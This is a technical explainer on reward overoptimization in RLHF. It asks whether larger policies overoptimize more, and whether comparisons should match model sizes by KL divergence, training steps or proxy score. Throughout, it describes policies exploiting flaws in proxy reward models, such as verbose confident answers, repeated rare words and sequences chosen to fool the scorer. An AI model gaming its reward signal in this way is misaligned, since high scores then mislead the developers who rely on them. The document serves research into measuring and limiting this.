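# Comparing reward overoptimization across model sizes: equal KL divergence, equal training steps or equal reward-model score

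## Reward overoptimization and the problem of comparing model sizes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments on pairs of responses, fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the scores and the real quality of the responses rise together at first, but after a while the scores keep rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

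Whether reward overoptimization is worse in larger language models matters to anyone who tunes a training recipe on a small model and then applies it to a large one. Published results appear to disagree, partly because researchers have matched small and large models in different ways.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, although their curves look alike. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. An overoptimized model has improved at earning reward, but higher reward no longer means better progress toward the developers' actual goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone, and repeated rare words that happen to raise the score.

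### The three stages of RLHF

The standard RLHF recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its general language model at the time, to imitate them. The resulting model is called the initial policy, or reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model being trained, and its actions are its responses.

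Next comes the reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 1 thus corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person picks the first response. Only differences enter the loss, so the scores have no natural zero, and the same raw score from two separately trained reward models need not mean the same thing.

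Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group only 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so some of the error comes from human disagreement.

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well, while limiting how much the policy changes at each update. A training step is one such round of generating, scoring and updating, though papers differ in how many responses they put into a step. Leaving aside an optional term that preserves general language ability, PPO maximizes the average of

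r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the current policy and π₀ the initial one. The second term is a penalty on drifting away from the initial policy, and Ouyang and colleagues added it specifically to limit overoptimization. Its weight β is the KL coefficient.

The average of that log-ratio over the trained policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a special case in which one keeps sampling from the initial policy until a response falls in a chosen subset. The KL divergence of the result is then minus the logarithm of that subset's probability under the initial policy. Restricting a model to a set of responses that it would have given 1% of the time therefore gives a KL divergence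 of about 4.6 nats.

The KL coefficient is easy to confuse with the KL divergence. A developer chooses the coefficient before training and measures the divergence during or after it. Two runs with the same coefficient can end at quite different divergences.

### A synthetic stand-in for human judgment

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality alongside the reward model's score. Human ratings would work, but collecting enough of them for a smooth curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human raters with a model.

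In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao and colleagues took the reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) from Ouyang and colleagues' work and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They generated pairs of responses from a policy and marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They set aside 10% for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized the policies against these proxies. The policies were GPT-3 models after supervised fine-tuning on the InstructGPT demonstrations, with 1.2B parameters in most experiments and 6B in a brief comparison of policy sizes.

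The team optimized the policies against the proxies using PPO and the simpler best-of-n sampling, recording the proxy score and the gold reward throughout. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and put proxy and gold on a comparable scale. The proxy-gold gap, which is the proxy score minus the gold reward, then shows how much of an apparent improvement is illusory. In nearly all the PPO runs, they set the KL coefficient to zero, so the policy drifted freely and each run produced a whole curve.

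One limitation of the design is that the synthetic labels contain no noise, whereas real contractors disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. Another is that the gold model is not a person, so the experiment measures only the harm from using a small learned scorer in place of a large one. The paper's first author, leogao, wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that the setup leaves out the mismatch between such labels and human intent, which plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

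### Best-of-n sampling and its KL divergence

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. A larger n means more optimization, and a simple formula in n gives the KL divergence.

Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. For an ordinary sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this density is also the ratio of new to old probability. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u]. Under the best-of-n density the average of log u is −1/n, so that

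KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1 this gives zero, for n = 1,000 about 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 about 10 nats, so the KL divergence grows very slowly with n. According to OpenAI's post, the true objective began to fall under reinforcement learning at around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization. Reaching that divergence by best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

The calculation assumes that no single response has appreciable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, not an equality. In their simplest counterexample, the model has only two possible outputs, equally likely. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when n is small enough that the samples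 are unlikely to include the same text twice. The formula is less reliable for short answers with only a few likely options.

### The two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, which they wrote as d. One simple form fitted the results for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

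Here R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and α and β are fitted to each curve. Papers also use β for the KL coefficient, which is a different quantity. In both formulas, the α term describes the gain and the β term describes what reduces it. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike those it was trained on. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its good fit over the larger range was a prediction.

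Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, and the peak follows from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which vanishes at

d* = α/(2β), where the gold reward is R(d*) = α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which vanishes at

d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is R(d*) = βd*.

The second height simplifies because log d* equals α/β − 1 at the peak, which reduces the bracket α − β log d* to β.

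The best-of-n score reaches its maximum at distance d = α/(2β). A caption in the paper's appendix mistakenly gives this expression as the maximum score itself. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the maximum score is 1.25.

The formulas also imply that the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (roughly 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The KL divergence at those points is 4 times and 7.4 times its value at the peak, respectively.

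The reinforcement-learning form breaks down near the origin. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without bound, so the formula implies an infinitely steep first gain, which no real run can have. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope of α at the origin, but found that it extrapolated substantially worse. The form they kept therefore describes the middle and late parts of a run. Its α is the gold reward at a divergence of 1 nat, where log d is zero, rather than the initial slope.

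*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a reason for the rise in gold reward. It analyzes a simplified problem in which the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. It proves that the gain in gold reward is at most roughly a constant times the square root of min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. While K is smaller than log M, the bound rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence no longer raises the bound, which then depends only on the amount of preference data. This can explain why gold reward levels off, but does not by itself explain why it falls.

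Aouad and colleagues also rebuilt the synthetic experiment with a 70B gold reward model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach closely followed the square root of log M. They trained no policy and only reranked or reweighted responses from a single 4B policy, so they did not test the effect of policy size.

### What "worse on larger models" could mean

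Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, concluded that larger policies benefit less from RLHF when the reward model stays fixed. The shorter claim that "RLHF works worse on larger models" has a definite meaning only if we specify what is equal between the models. At every point in a training run, the policy has a step count, a KL divergence, a proxy score and a gold reward, so comparing two runs requires picking a point on each. The matching variable is the quantity used to pick those points. A smaller benefit is also not the same as more overoptimization, since a larger model may simply start out better and have less to gain.

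In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6B to 8B parameters to write stories, with a fixed 4B language model as the judge and a separate 32B model as the gold standard. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 8B policy's gold rating peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy's around step 320. The larger policy therefore started to decline much earlier in training, whereas Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two experiments differ in task, training algorithm and type of reward model, so the matching variable alone may not explain the contrast. But the findings are compatible, because a small and a large policy need not reach the same KL divergence in the same number of steps.

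There are three main candidates for the matching variable:

- **Equal KL divergence** compares policies that have moved equally far, each from its own initial policy.
- **Equal training steps** compares policies after the same number of updates, which is the situation of a developer who reuses a recipe and its stopping point on a bigger model.
- **Equal reward-model score** compares policies that the same proxy rates alike, and asks which of them has the higher gold reward.

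"Model size" is also ambiguous, since RLHF involves at least two models. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters but used only 6B reward models. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2B and varied the size of the proxy reward model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the two together. Conclusions from one of these designs do not necessarily hold for the others. A larger reward model tends to be a better proxy, so when an experiment enlarges both models at once, the improvement in the reward model can hide a harmful effect of the larger policy.

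## What a KL figure measures, and what it buys at different sizes

KL divergence has the clearest definition of the three matching variables, but the number in a training log is an estimate that depends on the length of the responses and on the developers' choice of prompts. Two policies with the same KL may also differ quite a lot in how much their reward could have risen, because the possible gain depends on how much the reward varied among each policy's responses before training.

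### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can list every response that a trained policy could write, so researchers average the log-ratio of new to old probability over a sample of responses. The log-ratio of any one response is easy to compute. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

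log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

The sequence KL is the average of this sum over the policy's responses. Averaging sampled log-ratios gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. A response contributes a negative amount whenever the initial policy gave it a higher probability than the trained policy does, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative.

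Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this simple estimator with two alternatives. Write ρ for π₀(y|x)/π(y|x), with y drawn from the trained policy. The three estimators are

- k1 = −log ρ, the simple log-ratio
- k2 = ½(log ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

Neither k2 nor k3 can be negative. The k2 estimator is biased, but k3 is unbiased in theory because ρ averages exactly 1 under the trained policy, so the added term ρ − 1 averages zero.

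Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions of equal width and slightly different means. The first two rows below give his results, and the last extends his example to 8 nats using the exact formulas for normal distributions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate divided by the true KL divergence.

| True KL divergence | Spread of k1 | Bias of k2 | Spread of k3 |
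|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 20 | 0.2% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 nats | 2 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 8 nats | 0.5 | 400% | about 370 |

At small divergences, k3 is far better than the simple estimator, but in this example it loses its advantage above roughly 0.6 nats. This happens because a few responses are likely under the initial policy but very unlikely under the trained policy. They are rarely sampled, but ρ is enormous when they are. Overoptimization typically begins at several nats or more, so k2 and k3 are better suited to single tokens, where the divergence is small, than to whole responses.

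Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same weakness in a real language model. They trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, to write positive film reviews using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. From 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, they estimated the divergence at 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the simple estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, while k3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's bias to numerical instability in computing ρ.

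They propose a different estimator, called Rao-Blackwellized after the statistical theorem behind it. At every position, both models assign a probability to each possible next token. The simple estimator uses only the probabilities of the token that the policy drew. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator uses the probabilities of all possible tokens to compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, given the text so far, and adds up these values along the response. The only remaining randomness comes from sampling the text so far. The estimate is unbiased and never negative. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11 nats and its variance was about half that of the simple estimator, which would need about twice as many samples to match it.

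These standard deviations are small because each estimate averages over 512 prompts. They imply that the log-ratio of a single response typically differs from its mean by about 3.6 nats. With only 64 responses, the standard error would be about 0.45 nats, so two policies both estimated at 8 nats could easily differ by half a nat or more.

The choice of estimator also affects training when the objective includes a KL penalty. Amini and colleagues trained 18 film-review policies with each of two estimators in the penalty, using KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator produced 76% of the policies that no other policy beat on both reward and KL divergence. If a team trains its small policy with one estimator and its large policy with another, the two reward curves may differ for reasons unrelated to size. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator adds little computation, since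 the models already compute the full next-token distributions. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, used it to train an 11B Norwegian model and describe the overhead as negligible.

Two other details can make a KL match between policies unreliable. All these estimators assume that responses come from the current policy, but training code often reuses responses from a slightly older version. Amini and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. Reported KL is also an average over prompts, so both policies must be measured on the same prompts.

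### KL per token and KL per response

The sequence KL is a sum over tokens, so it grows with response length. A policy that differs from its initial policy by an average of 0.05 nats per token has a sequence KL of 10 nats if its responses are 200 tokens long, and 20 nats if they are 400 tokens long.

Suppose a small policy writes 200-token answers and a large one writes 400-token answers. Matching them at 0.05 nats per token compares the small policy at 10 nats with the large one at 20. Matching them at 10 nats per response compares the same small policy with an earlier checkpoint of the large one, at only 0.025 nats per token. If the large policy's gold reward peaks between 10 and 20 nats, it will still be rising at the per-response match but already falling at the per-token match.

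Sequence KL is the more natural choice for questions about optimization because the reward model scores whole responses and the limit on reward gain derived below depends on sequence KL. Per-token KL measures how far the wording has shifted locally, which is useful when lengths differ for reasons unrelated to the reward. But RLHF often changes length, since reward models tend to favor long answers. A policy that learns to write more adds to its sequence KL even if its per-token KL stays constant. Readers can convert approximately between the two figures if the mean response length is also reported.

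The conversion between per-response and per-token KL is only approximate because there are two ways to average. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 400, and each has a log-ratio of 10 nats, dividing the total of 20 nats by 500 tokens gives 0.04 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' per-token rates, 0.1 and 0.025, gives 0.0625. Per-token figures also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, so they are hard to compare across model families with different vocabularies.

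### Equal distances from different starting points

A 1B and an 8B model that each reach a KL divergence of 10 nats have moved equally far from their own initial policies, but not necessarily any closer to each other.

Restricting a policy to its best-scoring 1% of responses gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original policy, whatever the model's size. The change in quality may still differ between models, because a weak model's top 1% may consist of its few coherent answers, while a strong model's may be selected from answers that were nearly all acceptable.

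Models of different sizes can also need different amounts of KL divergence to produce the same behavior in every answer, because the rarer the behavior was at the start, the more KL divergence this takes. Suppose the proxy reward model overrates answers that end with a list of references. If the small model initially writes such a list once in 1,000 answers and the large model once in 20, always writing one takes 6.9 nats for the small model and 3.0 for the large. At an equal KL limit of 5 nats, only the large model could exploit the flaw in every answer. If the initial frequencies were reversed, only the small model could.

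### The square-root limit on reward gain

There is a limit on how much average reward any policy can gain at a given KL divergence, and the proof is short. Mroueh (2024) applies the argument to RLHF and best-of-n sampling in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, and Aouad and colleagues use a version of it in their proof about the limits set by preference data.

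Let K be the KL divergence of the policy π from the initial policy π₀, and let f be any function of the response. Construct a new distribution by multiplying each response's probability under π₀ by eᶠ and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The KL divergence of π from this new distribution cannot be negative. Writing that out gives

average of f under π ≤ K + log( average of eᶠ under π₀ )

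Now set f = t(r − m), where r is the reward, m is its average under the initial policy, and t is any positive number. Suppose that the reward's tails under the initial policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In exact terms, the average of exp(t(r − m)) under π₀ is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Statisticians call such a reward sub-Gaussian. Substituting this and dividing by t gives

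gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The inequality holds for every t, and its right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ. The result is

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

The derivation doesn't depend on how developers trained the policy, so no training algorithm can exceed the limit. The limit applies to both the proxy score and the gold reward, each with its own σ. When the reward is normally distributed, a policy can reach the limit. Reweighting the initial policy's responses by exp(tr) raises the average reward by tσ² at a KL divergence of t²σ²/2 nats, and the limit at that divergence is also tσ². Best-of-n sampling comes close to the limit. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages 3.24σ above the mean, and the limit at the corresponding 5.9 nats is 3.44σ.

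Mroueh also derives a limit on the gold reward of a policy trained against a flawed proxy. If the proxy overestimates the gold reward by enough, the limit subtracts a penalty proportional to a KL divergence from the square-root term. This resembles Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for best-of-n sampling, which subtracts a term in d² from a term in d. But Mroueh assumes the growing overestimate, so the result does not explain why real proxies behave that way. The penalty also uses the KL divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward, whereas the square-root term uses that of the policy trained on the proxy.

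Researchers at Anthropic reached the same square-root law in 2022 by considering small changes to a policy. KL divergence is zero when the policy hasn't changed and positive for a change in any direction, so for a small change of size ε it grows in proportion to ε², like height near the bottom of a bowl. The average reward generally isn't at a maximum before training, so it changes in proportion to ε. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

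The algebra shows what sets the slope. Let the new probability of each response be π₀(y)(1 + εh(y)), where h averages zero under the initial policy. The gain is ε times the covariance of r and h, and the KL divergence is approximately ε² times half the variance of h. Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ corr(r, h) · σ√(2K)

where corr(r, h) is the correlation between the reward and the change in the policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This is the earlier limit multiplied by a factor for how well the change is aimed at the reward.

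The Anthropic team saw roughly straight lines when they plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence. They took this as a sign that the policy stays close to where it started for most of RLHF training. The case of normally distributed rewards weakens that inference, because the best possible policy then follows a straight line at any KL divergence. The team also guessed that the line might be an upper limit, which Mroueh's result supports for sub-Gaussian rewards.

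### Why reward spread matters for a match at equal KL

Two policies at K = 8 nats, where √(2K) is 4, can have different maximum gains in reward. If the reward has σ = 1.0 over the first policy's initial responses, that policy can gain at most 4.0. If σ is 0.6 for the second, it can gain at most 2.4. The first policy could gain 2.4 with only 2.88 nats, while the second would need at least 22 nats to gain 4.0. The minimum KL divergence for a given gain is proportional to 1/σ², so even moderate differences in spread change it substantially.

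Two policies at the same KL divergence therefore have the same opportunity to gain reward only if their initial responses vary equally in reward. A policy that gains less at the same KL divergence may have started with responses that differed less in reward. This is one possible explanation for why Gao and colleagues' 6B policy gained less than their 1.2B policy without overoptimizing more.

The relevant spread is in reward among responses to the same prompt, because a policy cannot raise its reward by choosing easier prompts. The possible gain also depends on how the policy distributes its KL divergence across prompts. If σ = 1 for both of two prompts, a policy that moves 8 nats on each can gain an average of 4.0. A policy that moves 16 nats on one and none on the other has the same average KL divergence but can gain an average of only 2.8.

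Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this spread directly. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over a policy's responses to one prompt, then average it over prompts. Its square root is a rough guide to σ, although the σ in the limit can be larger if the reward has long tails.

Their main experiment used one initial policy, a fine-tuned version of the open model Pythia-2.8B, and an existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth scorer by shrinking the differences between ground-truth scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the reward variance ranged from 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained proxies, and was 0.111 for the sixth scorer and 0.256 for the ground truth. The limit on the gain is proportional to the square root of the variance,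 so when K is 8 nats, the limit on the proxy gain runs from about 1.3 for the sixth scorer to 3.2 for the proxy with the most variance. The limit on the ground-truth gain is about 2.0 whichever proxy the policy trains on. Even from the same initial policy, the proxy score can therefore rise by very different amounts at the same KL.

Low reward variance also slows training. Razin and colleagues prove that, with other factors fixed, the time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. In the experiment, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in proxy score after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in ground-truth reward. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models. The sixth scorer ranked every pair of responses correctly but still improved the policy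 more slowly than less accurate proxies.

Reward variance depends on the policy as much as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove this with an artificial case of two excellent answers and two reward models, each of which gives a high score to only one of the answers. A policy that almost never writes the answer its reward model scores highly gets nearly identical scores on everything it does write, so it hardly improves. The same reward model can quickly improve a policy that sometimes writes that answer, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

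They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies, of up to about 3B parameters, against four public reward models. The reward model that produced the largest ground-truth gain differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B gave the highest variance in proxy score for every initial policy and produced the largest rise in that score, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise correspondingly. A large spread in proxy score thus lets training move a policy further toward what the proxy rewards, whether or not that raises the ground-truth reward.

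In theory, spread could either shrink or grow with policy size. It could shrink because a larger model may write more consistently after supervised fine-tuning, or grow because a larger model may produce some excellent answers that a small model never could. The Anthropic team found roughly parallel reward curves across sizes, which suggests that spread and aim together changed little in their setup. Policies of up to 3B parameters are too small to show whether that holds for current systems. A team can measure the spread before training starts just by sampling several responses per prompt from each initial policy and scoring them.

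### Movement that earns no reward, and small changes with large effects

The formula with the correlation factor also shows how KL divergence can overstate the amount of optimization. A policy change that is uncorrelated with the reward increases the KL divergence but not the gain. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes exist and that they raise neither the proxy score nor the gold reward.

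Suppose a policy initially opens half its answers with a greeting, and training happens to make it always do so. This adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, so a policy at 8 nats that has made all ten has only 1.1 nats left for changes that affect the reward. With σ = 1, it can gain at most about 1.5, rather than the 4.0 that all 8 nats would allow. If noisy updates cause more of this drift at one model size than at another, a comparison at equal KL divergence will favor the policy that drifts less.

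The opposite error arises when a small, well-aimed change alters behavior substantially. Raising the frequency of a behavior from p to q, while leaving everything else as it was, costs

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a policy that refuses 5% of requests learns to refuse 50%, the KL divergence comes to 0.83 nats. Most researchers would consider that small, yet almost half the policy's answers have changed completely. The change is even harder to see in the per-token figure. If the first few words of a 400-token answer determine whether it is a refusal, nearly all the divergence falls on those words, but the average over the answer is only 0.002 nats per token.

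### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The square-root limit fails if very high rewards are too common under the initial policy. For tails somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's, Mroueh gives a limit of σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures the extra weight in the tail. With σ = 1, c = 0.5 and K = 8, the possible gain doubles from 4 to 8. Two initial policies with the same standard deviation of reward can thus have different limits because of responses too rare to affect the standard deviation much.

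*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies still heavier tails, where the chance that a reward r exceeds a value T falls roughly as exp(−T^θ), apart from constants. The sub-Gaussian case is θ = 2. For θ below 1, the average of exp(tr) can be infinite, and the derivation of the square-root limit no longer works.

Suppose θ = ½, so the chance of a reward above 10,000 is exp(−100). If the policy chooses a response from this extreme set once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.09 nats. If it instead chooses a response with a reward above 1,000,000 once in 10,000 times, the average reward rises by about 100, and the KL divergence is still only about 0.1 nats. By choosing even higher rewards even more rarely, the policy can reach any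 average reward while the KL divergence stays near 0.1 nats.

If those extreme scores are errors of the proxy, the gold reward gains almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and argue that a KL penalty alone cannot rule it out. If the gold reward has light tails, its gain at 0.1 nats cannot exceed about 0.45σ.

Their remedy is to constrain the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α. As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, and for larger α it gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a huge factor. In the example with rewards above 10,000, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 86 nats, against 0.09 nats of KL divergence, so a limit on it would exclude that policy. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to fool the reward model. In both settings,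 higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

It is less clear how often ordinary RLHF runs into this problem. A reward model applied to texts of limited length has a maximum score, so its tail cannot continue forever. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an extreme response before it can reinforce it, and no training run will directly sample a response with a probability of exp(−100). Training could only reach such a response through a series of intermediate steps that each score well. Mathematically, a small KL divergence does not rule out exploitation, but this does not mean that PPO will find the exploit. The tail also depends on what each initial policy tends to write, so the same reward model may be safe for a small policy and unsafe for a large one, or the reverse.

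### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling

Comparing training methods gives the clearest evidence that equal KL divergence need not mean equal optimization. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Gold reward also starts to decline at a higher KL divergence under reinforcement learning, so at a given KL divergence it has done less optimization and less overoptimization than best-of-n sampling.

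They explain that best-of-n sampling searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the result of the previous one, so the changes accumulate. The square-root limit also helps explain why the difference can be so large. For a normally distributed proxy score, best-of-n sampling at n = 1,000 achieves about 94% of the greatest gain possible at its KL divergence. If another method gains much less at the same KL divergence, most of that divergence must come from changes that do not raise the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

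"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Within one method, it gave smooth trends and consistent peaks. Comparing policy sizes at equal KL divergence is therefore most defensible when both runs use the same algorithm and settings.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold reward. A penalized run and an unpenalized run at the same KL divergence would therefore have different gaps between proxy and gold reward, even with identical policy sizes and reward models. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

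## Comparing sizes at equal KL divergence

KL divergence puts small and large policies on a common scale when the training algorithm, reward model and prompts stay the same. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, it rose almost steadily during training, so each value corresponded to one checkpoint. The gold reward followed a smooth curve in d, the square root of the divergence. Researchers can therefore plot two policies on the same axes and compare where each one peaks, how high the peak is, and how large the proxy-gold gap is at that point, even if one policy needed twice as many steps to get there.

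There is also a theoretical reason to expect peaks at similar KL divergences. In full, the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved for the gain in gold reward is

σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K and M are again the KL budget and the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the gold reward, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). The spread σ multiplies the gain but does not affect the budget. Two policies that differ only in spread would thus gain different amounts but benefit from the same budget. The model leaves out policy size, however, and its bound levels off where real gold curves often fall.

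### Gao and colleagues' two policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters, optimizing both against a 12M-parameter proxy with best-of-n sampling and PPO. They saw similar results when they repeated the experiment with a 3B proxy.

The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The difference is clearest for best-of-n sampling, which is also the fairer comparison because the same n gives both policies nearly the same KL divergence and there are no training settings that might suit one size better than the other.

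The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster, because changing the size of the proxy had moved the peak.

The proxy-gold gap was also almost the same at both sizes. Gao and colleagues do not specify whether this was at equal KL divergence or equal steps. They probably mean equal KL, since they plot gold reward against KL, but the distinction matters because the 6B policy had a lower KL divergence at any given step.

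Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to rule out a trend. Rafailov and colleagues later found that smaller policies overoptimize more when trained with direct preference methods.

There is some evidence from larger models that larger policies gain less. Hou and colleagues trained policies of 9B to 200B parameters against a fixed 32B reward model, and the average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policies grew. They kept the training strategy fixed and did not match KL divergence, so we can't tell from their result where the gold reward peaks.

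Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists larger policies among the proposed remedies for overoptimization, on the grounds that they have more room to increase reward at a small KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' experiment doesn't support this, since the larger policy gained less gold reward than the smaller one at the same KL divergence.

### What a shared peak implies

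The fitted reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd*. Two policies that peak at the same distance therefore have the same ratio α/β. If the larger policy's peak gain is 25% lower, its α and β must both be 25% lower, so its whole gold curve is the smaller policy's curve scaled down by 25%. The same is true of the best-of-n formula. If the formulas fit both policies, the larger one therefore also loses less gold reward per unit of d beyond the peak.

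But the proxy-gold gap did not shrink in the same way. Suppose the small policy has gained 0.8 in gold reward at its peak and the gap is 0.4, so its proxy score has risen by 1.2. If the large policy has gained 0.6 with the same gap, its proxy score has risen by 1.0. One third of the small policy's proxy gain is illusory, compared with 40% of the large policy's. In this example, the large policy overoptimizes more if we judge by the gap as a share of the proxy gain, but not if we judge by the absolute gap or the location of the peak.

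### The explanation from Bayesian inference

Gao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). In this view, the initial policy π₀ is a prior distribution over responses, and the reward acts as evidence. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

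where β is the KL coefficient and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, substitute this definition into the objective. For each prompt, it becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

A larger model is a better prior because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately. The factor exp(r/β) comes from the reward model and does not depend on the policy. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy therefore starts at a higher gold reward without putting more optimization pressure on the proxy.

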